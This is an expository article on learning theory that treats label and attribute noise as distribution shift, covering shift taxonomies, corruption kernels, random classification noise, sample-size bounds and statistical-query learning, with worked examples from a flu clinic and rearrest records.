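# Label noise and attribute noise as distribution shift: models and learning theory

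## Background: learning when training and test data differ

In supervised learning, an algorithm called the learner receives examples with known answers and produces a rule for predicting the answer in new cases. Each example pairs attributes (also called features or covariates) with a label, which is the answer. The standard theory assumes that training examples and test cases come from the same probability distribution, and errors in the training records break that assumption. Label noise means that some training labels are wrong, as when a radiologist misreads a scan. Attribute noise means that the labels are right but the attributes are wrong, as when a thermometer reads two degrees high. Either way, the learner trains on one distribution and its users judge it on another. Any such mismatch is called distribution shift, or dataset shift. Noise is a shift with a definite structure, because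 a random recording process turns the correct distribution into the one the learner trains on.

### A small supervised problem

Suppose a clinic wants to predict influenza from two yes-or-no attributes, fever and cough. Write X for the pair of attributes and Y for the label, with Y = 1 for flu and Y = 0 for anything else. The joint distribution P gives the probability of every combination of attributes and label. With invented figures it might look like this:

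| Fever | Cough | P(x) | P(x, Y=1) | P(x, Y=0) | η(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| yes | no | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.60 |
| no | yes | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| no | no | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.05 |

The last column holds the conditional class probability η(x) = P(Y=1|x), the chance of flu given the attributes. (Many learning theorists use the letter η for the rate of label noise, which is a different quantity.)

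A classifier h predicts a label for each x. A loss function assigns a number to each prediction, and the usual one for classification, the 0–1 loss, assigns 1 to a mistake and 0 to a correct answer. The risk of a classifier is its expected loss under a stated distribution, so with the 0–1 loss it is the probability of error. Predicting "no flu" for everybody has a risk of 0.32 here, the overall share of flu patients. Predicting flu only when both symptoms are present has a risk of 0.16.

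The Bayes classifier is the classifier with the lowest possible risk. With the 0–1 loss, it predicts 1 wherever η(x) is above one half and 0 wherever it is below. In the clinic, this means predicting flu exactly when there is fever. At each x, the classifier is wrong whenever the less likely label occurs, so its risk is the average of min{η(x), 1−η(x)}. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) traces this formula to a 1968 paper by Cover. For the clinic, the average is 0.02 + 0.04 + 0.06 + 0.02 = 0.14, and no classifier that uses only these two attributes can have a lower risk.

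### Learning from a sample

The clinic does not have this table, only m past records. The obvious approach is to compute each candidate classifier's average loss on those records (its empirical risk) and keep the classifier with the lowest. This is called empirical risk minimization (ERM).

Two yes-or-no attributes allow only 16 classifiers. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the empirical risk of any given classifier differs from its true risk by ξ or more is at most 2·exp(−2mξ²). The chance that this happens for at least one of the 16 is therefore at most 32·exp(−2mξ²), which for ξ = 0.025 drops below 5 percent once m reaches 5,170. If all 16 estimates are within ξ of the truth, the classifier with the lowest empirical risk has a true risk at most 2ξ, or 0.05, above the lowest possible. So with about five thousand records, the clinic can be 95 percent sure of a risk no higher than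 0.19.

Most useful classes of classifiers are infinite, so the VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension replaces the count of 16. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. It is 1 for thresholds on a line and 3 for straight lines in a plane. The number of examples that ERM needs grows roughly in proportion to this dimension.

Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, defines this sort of guarantee with two parameters. The accuracy parameter ε is the error the user will tolerate, and the confidence parameter δ is the tolerable chance that the learner exceeds that error. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) requires that, for every distribution over the attributes and every target rule in a given class, the learner produce, with probability at least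 1−δ, a classifier with risk below ε. The number of examples it needs must be polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ, the number of attributes and the length of the target rule's description. An efficient PAC learner also runs in polynomial time.

In this version a fixed rule determines every label, so η(x) is always 0 or 1 and the Bayes risk is zero. The agnostic version drops that assumption and requires only a risk within ε of the lowest risk achieved by any classifier in the learner's class. The clinic calculation gave this guarantee with ε and δ both at 0.05.

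This all assumes that the records come from P. If they come from a different distribution P̃, the empirical risk still converges as m grows, but to the risk under P̃. Diochnos uses a separate term for this quantity, the disagreement rate, because it measures how often a classifier disagrees with labels that may be false, not how often it is wrong. More data makes ERM better at minimizing the disagreement rate, but whether that also lowers the risk under P depends on how the two distributions are related.

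### Which part of the distribution changes

The joint distribution of attributes X and label Y can be factored in two ways. P(X)P(Y|X) corresponds to drawing the attributes first and then the label given the attributes, while P(Y)P(X|Y) corresponds to drawing the label first and then the attributes given the label. The two are mathematically equivalent, but *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) remarks that the first is convenient when the attributes cause the label and the second when the label causes the attributes, as flu causes fever. The standard kinds of shift differ in which factor changes and which stays the same.

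Under covariate shift, P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. Scott (2018), in *A Generalized Neyman-Pearson Criterion for Optimal Domain Adaptation*, gives the example of a disease classifier that is trained on data from volunteers in a clinical study and then used on the general public. The two groups have different mixes of attributes, but presumably a given set of attributes carries the same chance of disease in both. The idea goes back to Shimodaira in 2000, according to *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023).

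Under label shift, also called prior probability shift or target shift, P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays the same. This happens at the clinic every summer, when flu becomes rarer but causes the same symptoms. If the share of flu patients falls from 32 to 8 percent, then η, the chance of flu, falls from 0.60 to about 0.22 for a patient with fever and no cough. The best prediction for that patient changes from flu to no flu.

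Under concept shift, P(Y|X) changes. González and colleagues give a moved threshold as one example. If the clinic's laboratory lowers the viral load at which it reports a positive, the same patients with the same symptoms get more positive labels. They use the term only when P(X) stays fixed, because if every factor changes at once, there is nothing left to learn from.

The categories can overlap. González and colleagues point out that when the two classes never share an attribute value, a change in the class proportions meets the definitions of both covariate shift and label shift. The names of the categories also vary a good deal between authors.

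Ordinary label noise has the form of concept shift. The patients are the same, so P(X) is unchanged, and only the relation between attributes and recorded labels changes. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) base their theory in *Label Noise* on this view, treating the noisy distribution as the source of training data and the clean one as the target. Iacovissi, Lu and Williamson (2023), in *Corruptions of Supervised Learning Problems*, likewise list the common noise models and shifts in a single table, sorted by the factor that changes.

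This seems to be a serious problem, since concept shift is the worst of the three. A footnote in the thesis *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) gives a simple example. If P(Y=1|x) becomes 1 − P(Y=1|x) everywhere after training, the learner's correct predictions become wrong. Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable Joint Shift Revisited*, makes the general point that meaningful prediction is not feasible without either labels from the test distribution or some assumption linking it to the training distribution.

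Learning can fail even under covariate shift. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) collects constructions in which P(Y|X) does not change and the two attribute distributions are close by a standard measure, yet a learner with labelled training data and unlabelled test data has, with high probability, an error above one half. In these constructions, no single classifier in the class under study does well on both distributions.

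The best-known general guarantee is a bound by Ben-David and collaborators. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, presents it as an upper limit on a classifier's target error, equal to the sum of its source error, the discrepancy between the two attribute distributions, and the combined error on source and target of the best single classifier. This bound can be loose under label noise. Suppose a fixed rule gives the true labels, the learner's class contains that rule, and a clerk flips one in five training labels at random, while the test labels are clean. The discrepancy is zero because the attributes are unchanged. The true rule disagrees with 20 percent of the noisy labels, and no other classifier has a lower combined error. The bound therefore guarantees only that the true rule's error on clean cases is at most 0.2 + 0 + 0.2, or 40 percent, although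 its actual error is zero.

The bound is correct but almost useless here, because it ignores how the noisy distribution arose from the clean one. Theories of noise do better by using that information.

### Noise in the problem and noise in the records

The word "noise" has two meanings that should not be confused. Inherent noise is part of the clean problem: when η(x) lies strictly between 0 and 1, patients with identical attributes can have different true labels, even with perfect records. This is the source of the clinic's 14 percent Bayes risk. The second kind of noise comes from recording errors and affects only the training data. Scott explicitly says that label noise, in this second sense, adds to any uncertainty due to overlapping classes.

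Label noise and a real difference in the rate of flu can produce identical data. Of the clinic's patients with a cough and no fever, 20 percent have flu. If the clerk flips each label with probability 0.2, the recorded share of flu in this group is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. Another clinic with accurate records, where 32 percent of such patients have flu, would produce the same data for this group. No number of these records alone would be enough to tell the two clinics apart.

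Ushio and colleagues describe an extreme case in which two classes occupy completely separate regions of the attribute space, and each label is then flipped with some probability ν below one half. The irreducible error is ν if the classifier is judged on the recorded labels and zero if it is judged on the original classes, even though the data are the same. The "clean distribution" is the one on which the classifier will be judged, whatever inherent noise it contains, and the "noisy distribution" is the one from which the training examples come.

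It is not always obvious which distribution that should be. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small images in ten classes. Its makers searched the internet for each class name, shrank the images they found to 32 by 32 pixels, and had people remove the mistakes. For a later version, CIFAR-10H, other researchers showed the shrunken test images to new annotators and averaged 47 to 63 answers for each image. Tiny images are harder to judge, so the answers disagree more. Ushio and colleagues used these averages to estimate the Bayes risk, the lowest possible error, for a two-class version of the task. Their estimate was higher than the error a Vision Transformer had already achieved on the original labels. The annotators' uncertainty was real, but it came from a different labelling process from the one that produced the test labels.

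### Random errors and deliberate ones

Learning theory has to treat random and adversarial noise separately because an adversary can choose the changes that hurt the learner most. Diochnos distinguishes several kinds of noise and attack. Under random classification noise, chance determines whether each example's label flips. Under malicious classification noise, chance determines only which examples the adversary may alter, and the adversary then picks their labels, possibly using knowledge of all the earlier examples. Under full malicious noise, the adversary may replace the attributes as well. In a poisoning attack, the attacker can make a limited number of changes and chooses where to make them.

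The damage from noise depends less on whether it is malicious than on what the adversary may alter. In 1988 Kearns and Li proved that no PAC learner can tolerate full malicious noise at a rate of ε/(1+ε) or more, so a target error of 5 percent is unachievable once slightly under 5 percent of the examples are corrupt. Random label flips, by contrast, are tolerable at any rate below one half. An adversary who can change only labels, and only on randomly selected examples, is hardly worse than random noise. Diochnos shows that when the learner's class contains the true rule, ERM needs no more examples against such an adversary than against random flips. But if the adversary can choose which examples to corrupt, a fairly modest budget can be enough to make ERM return a very poor classifier.

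An adversary can attack a learner without using false data. *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions* (Larsen, Pabbaraju and Shetty, 2026) studies an adversary who inspects a clean sample and then adds correctly labelled points, so that the examples are no longer independent. Under random noise, each example is still an independent draw from one fixed distribution P̃, so it makes sense to treat random noise as distribution shift. An adversary who reacts to the sample requires a different theory.

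With random noise, the learner draws its examples from P̃, but its error is measured under P. Kearns and Vazirani use this setup in their textbook chapter *Learning in the Presence of Noise*, where the labels are noisy but the criterion for success is the same as in the noise-free case. They note that at a flip rate of one half, every label is a fair coin toss, so no amount of data or computing time will help. Below one half, they let the learner's running time grow with 1/(1−2ρ), where ρ is a known upper bound on the flip rate. This quantity is 5 when ρ is 0.4 and 50 when ρ is 0.49.

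In the simplest case, labels are flipped at a single fixed rate. The rate can also vary with the class or the patient, and the errors can be in the attributes. In each case, the question is when a learner that sees only noisy examples can do well on clean ones, and what it needs to do so. It may need extra examples, extra computation, or knowledge about the noise, such as the flip rate, which cannot always be estimated from the noisy data.

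## Noise as a random map on the joint distribution

A corruption kernel, known in probability theory as a Markov kernel, fully describes a random noise process. For every clean example (x, y), it gives a probability distribution κ(x′, y′ | x, y) over the noisy examples (x′, y′) that the learner may receive instead. For example, if a clerk flips one label in five at random, the kernel assigns probability 0.8 to the correct record and 0.2 to the same record with the wrong label.

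Averaging over the clean examples gives the noisy distribution:

P̃(x′, y′) = Σ P(x, y) κ(x′, y′ | x, y), summed over all clean pairs (x, y).

For continuous attributes, an integral replaces the sum over x. When there are finitely many possible examples, P is a list of numbers and κ is a matrix with a column for each clean example and a row for each noisy one, so the formula is ordinary matrix multiplication. Van Rooyen and Williamson define corruption this way in *A Theory of Learning with Corrupted Labels* (2018). They give the example of a learner who has only an apprentice's diagnoses but still wants to predict as well as the expert.

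*Subtract the Corruption* (2025) uses the same formula in studying how to remove the effects of bad data from an image classifier after training. Only some of the training examples there are corrupt, but a kernel can describe that case too. If one example in ten passes through κ and the rest are unchanged, the matrix for the whole process is 0.9 times the identity matrix plus 0.1 times κ.

### Rearrest as a noisy label

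Iacovissi and colleagues give an example from criminal justice in which a court wants to predict who will reoffend, but its records show only whom the police rearrested. They cite survey evidence that white Americans are at least as likely as black Americans to use or sell drugs, while black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it. Their model therefore gives white reoffenders a 1/5 chance of escaping rearrest and black reoffenders a 1/10 chance. These rates are illustrative, and the model assumes that the police never arrest anyone who has not reoffended.

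The kernel is a matrix whose columns are the true cases and whose rows are the records:

| Record | Black, reoffends | Black, does not | White, reoffends | White, does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, rearrested | 9/10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Black, not rearrested | 1/10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| White, rearrested | 0 | 0 | 4/5 | 0 |
| White, not rearrested | 0 | 0 | 1/5 | 1 |

Suppose each of the four true cases has probability 1/4. The first row gives 9/10 × 1/4 = 9/40, and the second gives 1/10 × 1/4 + 1/4 = 11/40. The full noisy distribution is (9, 11, 8, 12)/40.

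The kernel never changes anyone's race, so each group still makes up half of the records. But half of each group reoffends in the clean distribution, while in the noisy one the police rearrest 45 percent of the black group and 40 percent of the white group. A learner with unlimited records would find a racial difference in the labels that does not exist in the behaviour the court wants to predict.

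### Sorting kernels by input and output

Iacovissi and colleagues classify kernels by which variables they depend on and which they change. A simple corruption redraws one variable using only that variable's value. A 1-dependent corruption redraws one variable using only the other, and a 2-dependent corruption redraws one variable using both. The rearrest kernel is a 2-dependent label corruption because the new label depends on race and the true outcome.

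The common noise models fit as follows:

| Noise model | Variable changed | Chance of a change depends on | Input the kernel needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random classification noise | Y | nothing | Y |
| Class-conditional noise | Y | Y | Y |
| Instance-dependent noise | Y | X, and possibly Y | X and Y |
| Attribute noise | X | X, or nothing | X |

The last column differs from the published table, which lists random classification noise as a kernel with no input and instance-dependent noise as a kernel whose only input is X. Those entries correctly show what the flip probability depends on, but a kernel that flips a label must also take the original label as input. A kernel with no input would draw labels at random, regardless of the instance or its original label, and nothing could be learned from them.

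Iacovissi and colleagues assign covariate shift and label shift each a range of kernel types, because their definitions specify which factor stays fixed but not how the distribution changes. The simplest kernels in each range can produce these shifts only under very restrictive conditions. For example, a kernel that changes only labels leaves P(X) unchanged, but under label shift, a change in the share of flu patients normally changes the share of patients with fever. With two classes, a label-only kernel can produce label shift only if both classes have the same distribution of attributes.

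Covariate shift has a similar problem, because it requires P(Y|X) to stay fixed. A kernel that changes a patient's attributes but keeps the old label, as attribute noise does, generally changes P(Y|X). To keep P(Y|X) fixed, the kernel must either redraw the label from P(Y|X) at the new attributes or move patients only between attribute values with the same chance of flu.

### One-step corruption and exhaustiveness

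A one-step corruption applies an attribute kernel and a label kernel to the same clean example. Given that example, the new attributes and the new label are independent. Each kernel can depend on X, on Y or on both, so there are nine combinations. Iacovissi and colleagues exclude the two in which both kernels depend on the same single variable, and show that the remaining seven are the only one-step types.

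Some realistic errors happen in sequence. Suppose a faulty scanner blurs an image and a radiologist then labels the blurred version. The label now depends on the noisy attributes. The whole process is still a kernel, and it belongs to a residual class called non-factorized.

With that class included, the taxonomy is exhaustive, meaning that for any clean distribution P and any noisy distribution P̃ on the same space of examples, some kernel in it turns P into P̃. The proof uses a coupling, which is a joint distribution over pairs of clean and noisy examples in which the clean example follows P and the noisy one follows P̃. A coupling always exists, because one can draw the two examples independently. The conditional distribution of the noisy example given the clean one is then a kernel that turns P into P̃.

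The independent coupling also shows that exhaustiveness is a weak guarantee. The coupling's kernel ignores the clean example and draws a fresh one from P̃, so it does not describe how any error arose. P and P̃ also do not determine the kernel. In the rearrest example, the black group's figures would be the same if the police missed 1/5 of reoffenders and wrongly arrested 1/10 of the others, since 4/5 × 1/4 + 1/10 × 1/4 is also 9/40. Even exact knowledge of both distributions is therefore not enough to work out the flip rates without a further assumption, such as that the police made no wrongful arrests.

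Selection bias is a good test of the framework. Iacovissi and colleagues use the classical definition from Matthias Hein's chapter in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, in which P̃ is P multiplied by a bounded weight α(x, y), the ratio of the two densities. Suppose half of a clinic's patients live nearby but supply three quarters of its records. The weight is 1.5 for nearby patients and 0.5 for distant ones.

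Leaving every patient in place and multiplying by the weight does not give a Markov kernel unless the weight is 1 everywhere. Each column of a Markov kernel must sum to one, but here the columns sum to 1.5 for nearby patients and 0.5 for distant ones.

The exhaustiveness result implies that some Markov kernel still connects the two distributions. One such kernel turns half of the distant patients into nearby ones, which produces the right proportions but describes a change that never happened. Iacovissi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about mutually contaminated distributions, in which each noisy class is a mixture of the clean classes.

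### Label noise compared with label shift

For label noise, the kernel keeps x and changes only y. P(X) therefore stays fixed, and the chance of a positive label changes by a definite rule:

η̃(x) = (1 − ρ₊(x)) η(x) + ρ₋(x) (1 − η(x)).

Here ρ₊(x) is the chance that a true positive with attributes x gets a negative label, and ρ₋(x) is the chance of the opposite error. *Transfer Learning for Nonparametric Classification* (2019) uses "posterior drift" for any case where P(X) is the same and η differs, and gives differences in labelling accuracy as an example. Zhu and colleagues show that one can describe a label-noise problem equally well by its flip probabilities or by the pair η and η̃.

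As in the earlier example of two clinics, a real difference in the rate of flu can produce the same data as a difference in labeling. To separate the two, *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses the term "supervision drift" for cases where labels are indirect measurements and the way of measuring changes. In ordinary concept drift, the labels are assumed to track the truth, and the relation between attributes and truth changes.

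Label noise and label shift are easy to confuse because both usually change the share of positive labels. The flu clinic shows the difference. The table compares its clean distribution with the result of flipping 20 percent of labels at random, and with a summer in which only 8 percent of patients have flu:

| Quantity | Clean | 20% of labels flipped | Summer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share labelled flu | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
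| Share with fever | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| Share with fever among those labelled flu | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.75 |

Flipping raises the share labelled flu because the clinic has more patients without flu than with it, so false positives outnumber missed cases. The share would stay the same only if the two kinds of error were equally common. About a third of the people labelled flu now do not have it, and fever is much rarer among those labelled flu than before. In summer, the share with fever stays at 0.75.

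A clinic could detect the summer shift from temperatures alone, without any diagnoses. Label noise does not change the attributes, so unlabelled records contain no sign of it.

### Taxonomies based on what stays fixed

Most older classifications start from the factor that does not change. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) also uses the direction of causation. In its scheme, covariate shift applies only to problems where the attributes cause the label, and prior probability shift (label shift) only to problems where the label causes the attributes. Fraud detection is an example of the first kind, because a cardholder's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. Concept shift can occur in either kind of problem, but only one factor may change. Selection bias is treated as a cause of shift, not a type.

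They call concept shift the hardest type that anyone had tackled. They also list shifts in which both factors change, which they consider impossible to solve.

Label noise at the flu clinic falls into that last group. Flu causes fever, so the relevant factors are P(Y) and P(X|Y), and the table shows that flipping labels changes both. Yet learning from labels flipped at random, at a rate below one half, is among the most tractable problems in learning theory. The classification counts the factors that change but doesn't capture that a single number, the flip rate, controls both changes.

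Random label noise is not a factorizable joint shift either. Tasche studies this newer category, which includes both covariate shift and label shift. The ratio of the two densities must be a function of x multiplied by a function of y, so the odds of a positive label must change by the same factor at every x. Under 20 percent random flips, the odds of flu fall to about a third of their true value for patients with both symptoms (η = 0.90) and rise almost sixfold for patients with neither (η = 0.05).

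Invariance is still a better starting point than the kernel view for deciding what a learner can reuse. If P(Y|X) is the same in training and testing, the best prediction for each patient is the same too, and unlabelled test records are enough to correct for the new mix of patients. This holds whatever mechanism changed the mix, including selection, which the kernel view can describe only artificially.

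Kernels are better for showing how errors combine and whether they are reversible. Van Rooyen and Williamson point out that successive errors correspond to multiplying matrices. A corruption is reversible at the level of distributions if its matrix has a left inverse. In the rearrest example, dividing the black group's rearrest share of 9/40 by 9/10 recovers the true 1/4. For random flips of a binary label, the inverse exists at every flip rate except one half. Using the inverse requires knowing the kernel, which we may not be able to determine from the noisy data.

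### The gap in general shift bounds

The value of this extra structure is clearest when a fixed rule determines every true label and a clerk flips 30 percent of the training labels at random. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The distance between the clean and noisy distributions here is 0.3, because at each x the clean distribution puts all its weight on the true label and the noisy one moves 30 percent of that weight to the other label.

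Therefore, no classifier's clean risk exceeds its noisy risk by more than 0.3. Like the bound by Ben-David and collaborators, this bound is loose for the true rule, whose noisy risk is 0.3 and whose clean risk is zero. More records would make the estimate of the noisy risk more precise but would not reduce the added 0.3.

Modern bounds leave the same gap. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) bounds the target error by the source error plus a term for each kind of shift. It measures both shifts with optimal transport, which accounts for how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. The bound applies to regression as well as classification. In experiments on protein and image data, it followed the trend of the test error. The clerk's flips leave P(X) unchanged, so the covariate term is zero in the basic version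 of the measure. With absolute loss, the concept term is again 0.3.

The bound cannot be improved without further assumptions. Suppose the clerk selects 30 percent of patients by their attributes and flips all of their labels and no others. The total variation distance is still 0.3, but ERM learns a rule that fits the noisy labels perfectly and is wrong for exactly those patients. Its clean risk is 0 + 0.3, which equals the bound. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (2023) proves more generally that when flips may depend on the instance, the worst-case risk of even the best method has a lower bound proportional to the noise level.

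Random flips are different because they leave the true label in the majority at every x. Zhu and colleagues measure this with relative signal strength, which for two classes is (η̃(x) − ½)/(η(x) − ½), or zero if that ratio is negative. With 30 percent random flips, it is (0.7 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.4 where the true label is positive, and also 0.4 where it is negative.

If the signal strength is at least a number κ > 0 everywhere, then a classifier's excess risk on clean data is provably at most 1/κ times its excess risk on noisy data. Excess risk means risk above that of the Bayes classifier for the same distribution. For example, when κ = 0.4 and the Bayes classifier has zero risk on clean data, a classifier with a noisy risk of 0.32, which is 0.02 above the minimum, has a clean risk of at most 0.02/0.4 = 0.05. If the learner's class contains the true rule, more data drives the noisy excess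 risk to zero, so the clean risk also goes to zero.

A distance between distributions cannot replace relative signal strength. Zhu and colleagues give an example with three classes whose true probabilities are (0.05, 0.70, 0.25). By Kullback–Leibler divergence, the noisy version (0.10, 0.60, 0.30) is more than ten times closer to the truth than (0.25, 0.70, 0.05), but its relative signal strength is slightly lower, at 0.67 against 0.69. Classification depends on which class is most likely and by how much, and noise can shrink that lead even when it changes the distribution little overall.

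Even when the gap closes, the noise makes learning harder. *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (van Rooyen and Williamson, 2015) uses the fact that passing two distributions through the same kernel never increases the total variation distance between them, and often shrinks it. If two candidate clean distributions have the same P(X), random label flips at rate ρ multiply this distance by exactly 1 − 2ρ. At a rate of 0.3 the factor is 0.4, so the learner needs more examples to tell the candidates apart.

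## Labels flipped at random with one fixed rate

The simplest model of label noise is random classification noise, which Dana Angluin and Philip Laird introduced in 1988. A fixed target rule gives each example's correct label, and the noise flips that label with probability ρ, independently of the attributes x and of the flips on other examples. The learner is not given ρ, though it may be given an upper bound ρ_b below one half.

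### Why the best rule stays best

Take any rule h and let e be its true error. It disagrees with a noisy label in two situations. Either the label is intact and h is wrong, which has probability (1−ρ)e, or the coin flipped the label and h is right, which has probability ρ(1−e). The sum is

ρ + (1 − 2ρ)e.

If the flip rate ρ is 0.2, a perfect rule disagrees with 20 percent of the noisy labels, and a rule with a true error of 0.1 disagrees with 26 percent. A larger true error always means more disagreement, so the noise leaves the ranking of the rules unchanged. With enough data, ERM therefore needs no modification and no estimate of ρ to find the right rule.

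The derivation does not require a perfect rule, so the result also holds when none exists, as Diochnos points out. In the flu clinic, the best rule (predict flu if there is fever) has a risk of 0.14, and the rule that requires both symptoms has a risk of 0.16. After random flips at a 20 percent rate, the two rules disagree with 28.4 and 29.6 percent of the labels, respectively. Their order is the same, but the gap shrinks from 2 percentage points to 1.2.

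The gap vanishes at a flip rate of one half, and the order reverses above one half, so ERM would choose the worst rule in the class. The learner has to know that most labels are correct, because it cannot tell from the data alone whether the labels come from a rule with flip rate ρ or from the opposite rule with flip rate 1−ρ.

### How many examples it takes

A finite sample gives only estimates of the disagreement rates. Suppose the learner's class H is finite and contains the true rule, and call a rule bad if its true error is ε or more. The true rule disagrees with noisy labels at rate ρ, and every bad rule at a rate of at least ρ + (1−2ρ)ε. If every estimate is within half of the gap (1−2ρ)ε, no bad rule can come out ahead of the true one. Hoeffding's inequality, applied to each rule in turn, then gives the sample size of Angluin and Laird:

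m ≥ 2 ln(2|H|/δ) / (ε²(1−2ρ_b)²).

The square arises because the random error in an average of m labels shrinks like 1/√m, so detecting a gap (1−2ρ) times as wide takes 1/(1−2ρ)² times as many examples. The flu clinic, with its 16 classifiers, needed 5,170 clean records to come within 0.05 of the best classifier with 95 percent confidence. The same calculation gives about 14,400 records when the flip rate is 0.2, 129,000 when it is 0.4 and 517,000 when it is 0.45.

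When the class contains the true rule, this formula can be improved. Diochnos credits Laird with a bound that grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε². Comparing a bad rule directly with the true rule shows why. Where the two agree, they match or miss the same noisy labels, so only the k examples where they differ matter. The bad rule does at least as well as the true one only if the noise flipped at least half of those k labels, which has probability at most exp(−k(1−2ρ)²/2) by Hoeffding's inequality. Since k is about εm or more, a sample of order ln(|H|/δ)/(ε(1−2ρ)²) is enough. For 16 rules, one of them perfect, with a flip rate of 0.2 and ε and δ both at 0.05, a careful version of this argument gives 701 examples, compared with 14,359 from the first formula.

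The upper bounds on sample size cannot be improved by more than logarithmic factors. If two rules differ only at a single point of probability ε, a learner with m examples sees that point about εm times. Each time, the label is correct with probability 1−ρ, so telling the rules apart takes on the order of ln(1/δ)/(1−2ρ)² observations of the point, and therefore a sample of order ln(1/δ)/(ε(1−2ρ)²). Aslam and Decatur proved a general lower bound of this form in 1996. Together with an earlier bound by Simon, it shows that a class of VC dimension d requires a sample of order (d + ln(1/δ))/(ε(1−2ρ)²).

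### Finding a bound on the flip rate

ERM does not use ρ, but the sample size it needs depends on the bound ρ_b. Angluin and Laird showed how to get this bound from the noisy data when the class contains the true rule. In that case, the true rule disagrees with a share ρ of the labels and every other rule with at least that share, so the lowest disagreement rate in a large sample is close to ρ.

What counts as "large" depends on how close ρ is to one half, which the learner does not know. Diochnos presents a guess-and-verify procedure that finds an upper bound on ρ. It tries 1/4, 3/8, 7/16 and so on, halving the distance to one half each time. In round r it draws at least 2^(2r+3) · ln(2^(r+1)|H|/δ) new examples, which is enough to estimate every disagreement rate to within 2^−(r+2). It stops when the lowest estimate is below the current guess by more than that margin.

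Suppose the true rate is 0.2, with 16 rules and δ = 0.05. The first round uses 229 examples, and the procedure stops there only if the lowest estimate is below 0.25 − 0.125 = 0.125. That is improbable, and stopping would still return a valid bound, 0.25. The second round uses 1,005 examples and a threshold of 0.375 − 0.0625 = 0.3125. If the estimates are as accurate as intended, the true rule's estimate is now at most 0.2625, so the procedure stops and returns 0.375.

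This bound is valid but loose. With ρ_b = 0.375 in the Angluin–Laird formula, the learner would collect about 83,000 examples instead of 14,400. Diochnos also proves that when the procedure succeeds, ρ_b is at least a quarter as far from one half as ρ is. Not knowing the flip rate therefore multiplies the main sample by at most 16, however noisy the labels are.

If no rule in the class is perfect, the lowest disagreement rate is still an upper limit on ρ but no longer an estimate of it. At the flu clinic, the lowest rate is 28.4 percent, although the clerk flips 20 percent of the labels.

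### When minimizing disagreements is intractable

All of this treats ERM as a single step, but finding the rule with the fewest disagreements can be computationally hard. It is easy for symmetric Boolean functions, whose value depends only on how many of the n attributes equal 1. The learner groups the examples by that count and takes a majority vote of the labels in each group.

A monotone conjunction is a rule such as "fever and cough", which is positive when every attribute on a list is present. Angluin and Laird proved that finding the monotone conjunction with the fewest disagreements is NP-hard, even though such rules look simple. They reduced from the vertex cover problem, which is to choose as few points in a network as possible so that every link has a chosen point at one or both ends.

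The reduction creates one attribute for each of the n points. Each point becomes a positive example in which only its own attribute is 0. Each link becomes n+1 identical negative examples in which only the attributes of its two endpoints are 0. Misclassifying one link produces n+1 disagreements, more than misclassifying all n positive examples, so the best conjunction must reject every link by including the attribute of at least one endpoint. Each included attribute causes exactly one disagreement, on the positive example for its point. The best conjunction therefore consists of the attributes of a smallest vertex cover. For three points linked in a row, it is the middle point's attribute alone, with one disagreement.

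The theorem applies to arbitrary labelled samples, including those that don't look like a true conjunction with random flips. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can minimize disagreements on all such samples. But a learner may find a good conjunction without minimizing disagreements, and Angluin and Laird gave an efficient algorithm that does. Practical systems usually replace the 0–1 loss with a convex one, which is easier to minimize but may rank rules differently.

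### Learning from statistics alone

The standard algorithm for learning conjunctions from noise-free data starts with a list of every attribute and its negation, and deletes any that are false in some positive example. A single flipped label can ruin the result. If a patient with no symptoms gets a positive label by mistake, the algorithm deletes fever, cough and every other unnegated attribute, and never restores them.

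The textbook chapter *Learning in the Presence of Noise* replaces these irreversible deletions with estimates of probabilities. For each of the 2n literals (an attribute or its negation), the learner estimates how often the literal is false, and how often it is false while the label is positive. A literal that is almost never false makes little difference whether or not the rule includes it, and one that is often false in positive examples does not belong in the rule. If the learner keeps only the literals that are false with probability at least ε/8n, and false while the label is positive with probability less than ε/8n, each of the two possible kinds of error totals at most 2n · ε/8n = ε/4.

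*Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries* (Kearns, 1998) turned this idea into a general model. The learner submits queries and has no direct access to examples. Each query specifies a yes-or-no property χ(x, y) of a labelled example and a tolerance τ, and the learner receives an estimate, accurate to within τ, of the probability that a clean example has the property. An efficient learner may make only polynomially many queries, the properties must be quick to check, and 1/τ must be polynomial. Without the limit on 1/τ, a learner could extract details that could not be estimated from a sample of reasonable size.

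Kearns proved that any class that is efficiently learnable in this way is also efficiently learnable from randomly flipped labels, at any rate below one half. The proof recovers the clean answer to each query from noisy data:

1. Split the attribute values into two regions. In region A, changing the label changes whether the example has the property. In region B, the label makes no difference. Membership depends on x alone, so flipped labels do not affect it.
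2. Estimate the probability p of region A, and the probability r that an example is in region B and has the property. Noise affects neither number.
3. Within region A, estimate the share q̃ of noisy examples that have the property. A flipped label always reverses the answer there, so q̃ = ρ + (1−2ρ)q, where q is the clean share. This is the same formula as for disagreement rates.
4. Solve for q and combine the regions. The clean answer is p(q̃ − ρ)/(1−2ρ) + r.

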